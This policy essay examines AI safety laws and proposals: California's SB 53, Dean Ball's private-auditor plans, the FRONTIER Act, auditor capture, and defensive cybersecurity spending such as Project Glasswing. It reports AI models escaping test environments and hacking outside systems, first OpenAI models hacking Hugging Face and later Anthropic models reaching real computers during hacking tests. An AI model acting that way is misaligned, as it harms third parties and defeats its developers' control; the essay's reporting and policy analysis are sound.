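That July OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was close to the kind of event SB 53 was meant to reveal, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover it. This may be because the law's definition of an incident excludes a loss of control that injures nobody unless it does enough damage to be a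 catastrophe, and its rule about deceptive models leaves out some behaviour during tests.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but in August the company asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A public-choice economist might suspect that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals, but it may simply have wanted to sound cooperative because its models had just hacked somebody.

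California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). As far as is publicly known, he has not fined any company under SB 53. The case still shows that the state can demand documents when it has reason to suspect something, as it did here because OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

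### Companies that write their own rules

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives a company a reason to promise little. Suppose two developers test their models equally well. One promises to publish a loss-of-control score with every release, and the other promises to assess such risks "where appropriate". If each releases a model without a score, only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest a vaguer framework the next year, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes a justification.

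OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits this worry. A separate document for legal purposes lets the company keep some internal practices out of its legal promises, and OpenAI said its older framework included practices "beyond current legal requirements". But OpenAI also added a loss-of-control category to the new document, and it could have described that category much more vaguely.

The fines are too small to change a large developer's plans. If finishing an assessment would delay a release by a week and cost $50 million in sales, paying a $1 million fine would be much cheaper than waiting, even if the fine were guaranteed. Even if a court counted all four missing tiers in each of OpenAI's three reports as separate violations, it could impose at most $12 million. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit in which the victims use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, could cost far more.

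That second possibility also discourages companies from being frank. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November quoted executives' own warnings to support their case, and a candid risk assessment would be even more useful to a plaintiff. SB 53 protects a company's mistaken statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not stop others from using the company's true statements against it. The confidential reports to the state reduce this problem but leave the public less informed. California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will not name the companies.

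### Checking what companies report

Ball mainly complains that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a way to check routinely that companies follow their frameworks. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that lists Ball among its advisers, describes SB 53 more positively, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But the text of SB 53 mostly provides for checks after something has gone wrong, through incident reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits. The report itself recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

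An outside check can be useful even when a company's conclusion is right. Suppose a developer reports that the danger from its models is low and credits its safeguards. An evaluator who can see the company's internal tests might agree, but find that the danger is low because the models aren't yet capable of doing much harm. The danger could then rise with the next release even if the safeguards stayed the same, and people who read only the company's summary would have no warning. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't give those evaluators a right to see anything.

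### Flexible standards when nobody knows the best ones

Ball doesn't see companies' freedom to write their own frameworks as clearly a fault. Nobody knows yet which safeguards work best, and he expects engineers rather than officials to find out. If California had fixed one set of tests in 2025, companies might have spent 2026 passing tests that no longer measured the main dangers. *Trust but Verify* makes the related argument that acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting too long may leave people unprotected. It recommends disclosure to collect the evidence that later rules will need.

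The argument is strongest where experts disagree, for example about how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. A legislator who wrote one side's method into law would give that method more authority than it deserved.

But flexible rules produce useful evidence only if companies follow them and report the results. California did not need to know how to measure loss of control to notice that OpenAI had published no score for it. Ball's own draft has a wider definition of an incident, which does not require a theory of AI safety either. Ball accepts much of this, arguing that the more freedom a law gives companies to choose their standards, the more it matters that somebody checks whether they keep to them. But he thought California and New York were probably right to drop the audit requirements in their early drafts, because the drafts had not settled who would do the audits or what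 qualifications the auditors would need.

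## Private auditors licensed by government

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Dean Ball proposed that government license and supervise private bodies that would oversee AI developers, instead of supervising the developers directly. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would make a version of this compulsory for the largest developers.

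### The plan of April 2025

The plan would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may join one of the bodies or stay out. If it joins, the body certifies that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
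4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, so people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models can't sue it in tort.
5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits each body from time to time and can revoke its licence for negligence. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

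Suppose a fraudster uses a model to empty thousands of bank accounts. The victims could normally sue the developer for negligence, but not if the developer was certified and had done nothing worse than be negligent. If the model escaped from the developer's computers and stole the money itself, the victims could still sue. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

Ball offers the shield to persuade developers to join. In a version of the plan for state legislatures, published in Hyperdimensional, he adds that lawsuits give developers a reason to hide unlikely dangers so they can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen them.

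The state version would have protected certified developers from all tort claims. One reader called that too extreme, because auditors can check only the precautions they know about, while the fear of paying for a bad outcome makes a company look for others. Another doubted that any existing safety test was good enough to justify a certificate. The April paper has a narrower shield and suggests limiting it further, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. Safety advocates should prefer the limit, since a full shield would excuse developers from paying for the largest disasters.

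### Competition between regulators

Ball bases his case for private bodies on public choice theory. He expects AI to threaten the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers, bankers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby. Lawyers might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal answer from an AI system. Ball would therefore give his commission no broad power to make rules. It would judge little beyond whether an applicant is technically able to do the work.

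He also points out that people distrust monopolies in most industries but assume regulation must be one. Under his plan, a body that demanded useless paperwork would lose clients to one that didn't. Start-ups or developers of open models might have their own body. He expects private bodies to adopt AI in their work faster than government would, and he doubts Congress would pay for a good regulator. His example is the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which remains underfunded although both parties support its work.

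The idea of competing regulators comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. In their version, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.

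Because joining Ball's plan is voluntary, it could end up auditing the companies that least need it. Careful developers already do most of what an auditing body would require, so they can earn the shield at little cost. A reckless developer would have to spend much more, so it may prefer to risk being sued. Ball accepts that some developers will stay out, and sees their choice as a test of whether private oversight is better than lawsuits. But a developer chooses whichever option is cheapest for itself, and that may not be the safest one for everyone else.

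### From certificates to company audits

By February 2026 Ball was describing a smaller role for the private bodies. The 2025 plan had them writing the standards, but in Hyperdimensional he proposed that AI verifiers start by checking whether developers keep their own published safety promises. He compared this to financial auditing, in which private accounting firms check companies' accounts against principles written by a private board, which a federal agency supervises. He estimated that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on average. He did not repeat the offer of a liability shield.

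He made a fuller proposal in June, after the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wanted a federal version of the state disclosure laws. Private auditors would check whether each developer follows its own safety framework and examine how it controls the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not review models itself.

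Ball wanted auditors to oversee companies rather than individual models, because models change too fast. He also worried about the cost of delay. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that developers recover much of what they spend on a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If officials must approve each model, every week of review shortens that period. Auditors who work inside a company all year don't have to hold up any particular release.

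Readers of the June essay objected in Hyperdimensional that checking a company against its own framework is circular, since a company that promises little will pass easily. By one reader's account, Ball conceded the point and expected standards to converge as people gained experience. That reader suggested that auditors meanwhile ask what a company had given up for safety, such as a profitable training method it had rejected. A company with an undemanding framework would have little to show them. But it could exaggerate its sacrifices, and the reader admitted that companies can game such evidence.

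### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a wide-ranging AI law on 4 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Ball considered it the closest proposal yet to what he wanted. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill taken from that draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December. It will lapse if it isn't passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

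The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun or finished training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did |
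| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The yearly audit is close to what Ball proposed in 2026. The verification organisation has a harder job, because it must judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, so a company could not satisfy it by keeping weak promises. The verifier would also examine models that the company uses only internally, and it would have a right to see unredacted records and interview staff. Outside evaluators of frontier models have usually had much less access.

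The verifier would send a report at least every six months to the company and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company could not suppress a bad report or negotiate over it before officials saw it. The company would have two weeks to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to say whether that is enough. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. But the bill sets no penalty for ignoring the verifier's advice, and it does not stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime. The Under Secretary could write regulations that require some corrections.

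The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds in the table but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model for $2 billion, that company would escape verification until Congress changed the law.

### The test that verifiers would apply

A model passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and carries a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but the definition doesn't require it because the model already passes. A model with the same risk but only $50 billion of benefits would fail. The definition therefore allows more valuable models to be more dangerous.

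It also requires estimates that nobody knows how to make. If eight billion lives are worth $1 million each, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 billion, and the $200 billion model fails. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model passes. Ball opposed detailed government standards because he doubted that officials could get such matters right. The bill gives the judgement to private experts, but they have no better data on extinction than officials do.

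Under the June draft, a Commerce Department centre would set the acceptable level of risk with help from the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supported the draft. The July bill defines the level itself but still leaves officials a great deal of influence. A would-be verifier must submit its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary can license it only if every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. An official who disliked a developer could pressure it by questioning its verifier's methods.

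Tabarrok worried mainly about governments using AI for their own purposes. The bill barely addresses this, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before completing a technical assessment, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and share it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Companies that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and individuals who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

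Nobody could challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill the Secretary could have imposed a similar shutdown and lifted it before any judge considered the evidence. But the Secretary would have had to state a preliminary basis in writing, tell the company what would get the order lifted, and send a copy to four congressional committees within three days.

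The bill also limits the powers that officials already have. Neither the president nor any agency could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue if they tried. This answers much of the objection that a new AI law would just add to officials' power. But the limit applies only when officials act for that reason. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter in June warned that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. A future Secretary could describe a danger in those terms and claim that the export laws still applied, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

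### Whether a sceptic can support it

A sceptic who mainly opposes government approval of each model can support most of this bill. A developer could release a model without permission, even if its verifier objected. States could no longer make their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reports, which would probably displace most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Ordinary lawsuits would still be possible, because states could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. Hanson and Weil would like this more than Ball's 2025 plan, which would have barred some of those lawsuits.

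The bill is much harder to accept for someone who distrusts official discretion in general. The largest developers can't opt out, and one cabinet member could halt a model for six weeks without a judge's approval. Kristian Stout already thought that verification organisations would amount to state oversight in another form, and the bill is good evidence for that view. But officials took drastic action in June without such a law. A sceptic who expects that to happen again might reasonably prefer a power with deadlines and written reasons to one without them.

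Ball has a stake in the answer because he has moved to OpenAI, which would almost certainly have to hire a verifier. But the change from his first plan doesn't obviously favour OpenAI, since that plan, from 2025, would have protected developers from lawsuits, while the bill protects verifiers instead. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury.

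Without such immunity, few organisations would agree to vouch for a frontier developer, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. It would mainly fear losing its licence, which the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke if a model the verifier approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

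### Auditors who please their clients

Public-choice theory applies to private auditors as much as to officials. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Ball lists industry capture and box-ticking audits among the ways his proposal could fail.

Financial auditing, his preferred comparison, has failed in this way. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while Enron was hiding huge debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen soon followed. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required them to replace the partner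 in charge of each audit every five years.

The FRONTIER Act has some comparable protections. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. A company and its yearly compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But a very large developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill does not limit how long a developer can keep the same verifier or what else the verifier can sell it, though the Under Secretary's regulations might.

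Credit-rating agencies are a closer match in one respect, because government rules created much of the demand for their opinions. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so banks needed good ratings whether or not they were accurate. The banks also paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Some of those ratings may have been honest mistakes about house prices, so the figure may overstate how much the payments distorted ratings.

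An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

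The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. It doesn't include the assigned auditors or the common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI companies still test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. It proposes an independent organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, which would move AI auditing towards the Gujarat system.

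Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers would weaken the competition that Ball thinks makes private oversight better than a government agency. A developer could not leave a verifier that wasted its time, and officials would gain another power they could misuse. Safety advocates will probably accept these drawbacks more readily than sceptics, because they worry more about lenient auditors than burdensome ones.

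Some auditors avoid the problem by refusing money from AI developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Ball advises without pay, takes no money from frontier developers or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its head, Miles Brundage, said that it accepted no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind. Charitable donors could probably support a few such organisations. But an unpaid auditor still needs the company's permission for internal access, unless a law grants that access.

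### Where the verifiers would come from

Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, asked who would audit frontier developers when they could work for one instead. He guessed that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers, and AI companies pay them far more than an auditor could. Fortune (2026) published a more hopeful view, that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and so draw engineers and security experts into the field. This could happen over several years, but the bill gives very large developers only one year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for a client is licensed.

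Until then, many verifiers would be former employees of the companies they assess. They might still own shares in those companies or hope to return. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards of verification bodies, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry. Each of these rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

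### Competing on leniency

When several bodies offer the same certificate, developers may choose the most lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that a negligent body lose its licence and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. In his example, a lax body secretly agrees to let one developer skip an expensive fix, and attackers then steal data from hundreds of millions of users. An innocent rival that used the same body also loses its protection, but can find another body.

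How well the threat of revocation works depends on how long a developer would go without protection if its verifier lost its licence. Suppose the protection is worth $300 million a year to the developer. Meeting a strict verifier's standards costs $50 million a year and meeting a lax one's costs $5 million, so the lax verifier saves the developer $45 million. If revocation would leave the developer unprotected for a year, it should choose the strict verifier only if the lax one has more than a 15 per cent chance of losing its licence each year. If the developer could join another verifier within three months, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The threat would probably work better on the verifiers, because one that lost its licence would lose its whole business.

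Governments can also find it hard to close an important auditor. After Andersen's collapse, only four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they accepted a $456 million settlement in 2005 instead of seeking a conviction. Many observers thought they feared leaving only three firms. If two verifiers served all the frontier developers, revoking one licence would leave half the industry without a verifier.

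Real examples of competing regulators are scarce. Ball has pointed to FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, but it is practically a monopoly. Asked for a better example, he named the Alternative Investment Market, part of the London Stock Exchange. Companies that list there must hire a private adviser, which checks that they follow the rules and reports breaches to the exchange. The advisers compete for clients, much as the private regulators Ball proposes would. Joseph Gerakos and colleagues found that companies on this market earned lower returns after listing and failed more often than companies on conventionally regulated exchanges. Riskier companies may choose this market, but the comparison gives little reason to think that competition made the advisers strict.

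*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes the same pressure, arguing that without credible rules, auditors who do the work properly lose business to those who don't. Investors eventually notice bad accounting because companies go bankrupt, but a bad AI verifier might go unnoticed for much longer. If it overlooked a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe at each of five clients, and the risks were independent, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge the verifier's methods without waiting for a disaster.

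### Keeping rivals out

Ball also worries that audits could become too expensive for new companies, and that verifiers might join established developers in lobbying for rules that discourage competition. He hopes AI will make audits cheap. The FRONTIER Act protects most newcomers by requiring licensed verification only from very large developers, although a much smaller company may need the yearly compliance audit. A start-up that, over three years, had spent $1 billion on AI and earned just over $50 million in revenue would need that audit. If it cost $5 million, it would equal about 30 per cent of the start-up's average yearly revenue but only 1.5 per cent of its average yearly AI spending. That expense would be a nuisance, but it is unlikely to keep such a company out of the market.

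The verifiers may be the more persistent lobby. Once a law requires companies to buy their services, verifiers will gain from every extension of it to smaller companies or new kinds of risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private AI governance and where Ball was a fellow, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Fathom may well be right, but auditors would have the same concentrated interest in the rules that Ball expects lawyers and doctors to have. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence and on barriers to entering their market, but not on whether verification has made AI safer.

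## Public spending on defence against AI-enabled harm

Liability, insurance, disclosure and private auditing all put pressure on AI developers. A government could instead protect the people and systems that dangerous AI would harm, for example by paying for software repairs or stockpiling masks before a pandemic. This suits regulation sceptics because it gives officials no power over anyone's model. It also helps against AI that American law can't reach. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use an American model, a Chinese one or no AI.

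Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave this approach its best-known name, defensive acceleration or "d/acc". He writes in *d/acc* (2025) that he is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI could kill people or permanently take power from them. He therefore wants inventors to favour technologies that are more useful for defending than for attacking. The "d" also stands for "decentralized and democratic", because a government or company that controlled everyone's defences could use them to rule. Clean indoor air is a good example, since it reduces infections without tracking or confining anyone.

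| Defence | How it reduces harm | Help against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Removes flaws before attackers use them | Some, if the AI has to break in |
| Screening DNA orders | Makes it harder to buy the parts of a dangerous virus | Some, if the AI needs a supplier |
| Detecting outbreaks | Finds a new disease before hospitals fill up | Some, if the AI uses a disease |
| Stockpiling masks | Keeps essential workers safe until there is a vaccine | Same |
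| Securing model weights | Stops thieves from copying a model | Some, if the AI tries to copy itself elsewhere |
| Safety research | Looks for ways to make AI follow its makers' intentions | Potentially the most |

### Why markets provide too little protection

Suppose a network that tests sewage for new viruses costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth building. But a hospital company that would bear a thousandth of the loss gains only $10 million a year from the network, and the company would be protected even if somebody else paid. Economists call such a network a public good, because it protects people whether or not they paid, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection others get. Private companies usually supply too little of a public good.

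Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, has the same problem. Thousands of companies may depend on one piece of code that a few volunteers maintain, and each company can wait for another to pay for repairs.

DNA screening needs more than public funding. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, but this costs money and delays customers, while the harm it prevents would mostly fall on strangers. If even one supplier doesn't screen, a terrorist can order from it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Dean Ball helped write, would require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen. A supplier with enough other customers could still refuse, so a complete solution would probably need a law.

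Screening also needs constant updating. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported using AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar, and found that many of the designs got past the screening software. After the software's makers updated it, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

A government can pay for public goods, but public-choice economists would ask whether it will. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US counties in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that politicians neglect distant dangers therefore applies to defensive spending too, though neglecting defence at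 least does not create a new danger.

### What Washington has done

The Action Plan also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, and cooperation between government and developers to protect models from spies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats, the first such centre not tied to one industry. The plan also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the screening and testing measures important.

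The Action Plan was a list of recommendations, and spending has been modest. In 2024 Congress allowed the AI centre's predecessor up to $10 million, a tenth of the initial funding of Leading the Future, an industry campaign network. Two weeks after the Action Plan was published, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can design mRNA vaccines for a new virus unusually quickly, so the cancellations were hard to reconcile with the plan's concern about biosecurity.

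The June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary model reviews also started several cyber-defence programmes. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gave the government's cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue binding security instructions to civilian federal agencies. It also required the agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to divide up the search for software flaws, confirm which were real, and decide which to repair first.

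The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and it made all the programmes depend on funds from Congress. It set deadlines for starting the programmes but no targets for what they should achieve, and it didn't require anyone to publish results. A rural hospital with one computer technician may get a powerful tool for finding flaws but lack the staff to fix them.

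### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a private attempt to do much of the clearinghouse's job. It began in April 2026, when the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. Business customers used a separate Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

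Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers do most of the repairs. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Only the companies with paid engineers could keep up, as one would expect if shared software is a public good. Most of Anthropic's contribution also went towards finding flaws, although the shortage was of people to check and fix them.

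VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws, published a harsh assessment of Glasswing in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The comparison makes Glasswing look worse than it was. Nobody had yet checked most of the 37,966 findings, so the maintainers had not had a chance to fix them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12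 per cent. That is much better than VulnCheck's figure, but most of the flaws still had no confirmed fix.

Many findings were also less serious than they first appeared. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at flaws that both Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them as serious, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent as serious. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore waste a lot of time on the wrong repairs.

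These figures don't measure how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if people had repaired them in time. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. The company then offered free, regular scans to open-source projects and sent engineers to help protect power grids and water systems.

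### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks within months. He said AI let attackers find and use old weaknesses on a much larger scale, though it had not created new kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that defenders were working faster too. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

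Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security professionals built to test their clients' defences. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

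This strongly supports the defensive approach. Restrictions on American frontier models would have done little about attackers who used open models, while ordinary updates and better passwords would have stopped most of them. However, the NCSC mainly sees attacks that victims notice and report, and a clever new attack is more likely to go unnoticed. In early December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave a stronger warning that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. Basic precautions might therefore work less well against the next attackers than they did in the autumn.

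The November findings also show that money for new tools is not enough, because many organisations don't use the defences they already have. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure needed to take up the help available and invest far more. Basic security mostly protects the company that pays for it, so the theory of public goods can't fully explain why companies neglect it. Some managers underestimate the danger, and others know that customers will suffer part of the harm.

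A government could require hospitals, banks and water companies to meet minimum security standards. But that would mean regulating thousands of organisations instead of a handful of AI developers, and a sceptic worried about compliance costs might not consider it an improvement.

### Defences that arrive too late

AI can help attackers and defenders find the same software flaw, but defenders also have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

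Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a criminal discovers a particular flaw. The chance of discovery is then about 60 per cent over 90 days, 26 per cent over 30 days and 13 per cent over two weeks. Serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. A shorter disclosure deadline helps if the maintainers can patch the flaw in time. If they can't, criminals may learn about it from the published report.

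In the long run defenders may have the advantage over attackers, since developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program. Anthropic expects this but says the period before then is risky. Withholding the strongest models from the public for a few months would give defenders more time, and Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos. If a competitor had immediately released a similar model, defenders would have lost most of that time. So defensive spending may work best alongside some control over when companies release models.

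Misalignment is a harder problem for this approach. A misaligned model may already be running on its developer's own computers, with permission to write code and use the internet, so defences against intruders would do little to stop it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The test environment was misconfigured, so better security might have prevented them. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Patching other people's software wouldn't change that willingness, though research on alignment might.

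### Who gets the contracts

Defensive spending also attracts rent-seeking, and the US stockpile of emergency medical supplies is a bad precedent. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of a decade nearly half of the stockpile's roughly $500 million annual budget had been spent on anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, which lobbied heavily. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year.

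AI companies could benefit in a similar way. The June order encourages public bodies and infrastructure operators to defend themselves with frontier models, so developers could profit from selling both the technology that creates a danger and the protection against it. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check its claims (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Even so, a wasteful contract usually does less damage than a badly designed rule, because it increases the danger only if it uses up money that would have bought something better.

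### Why safety advocates want oversight as well

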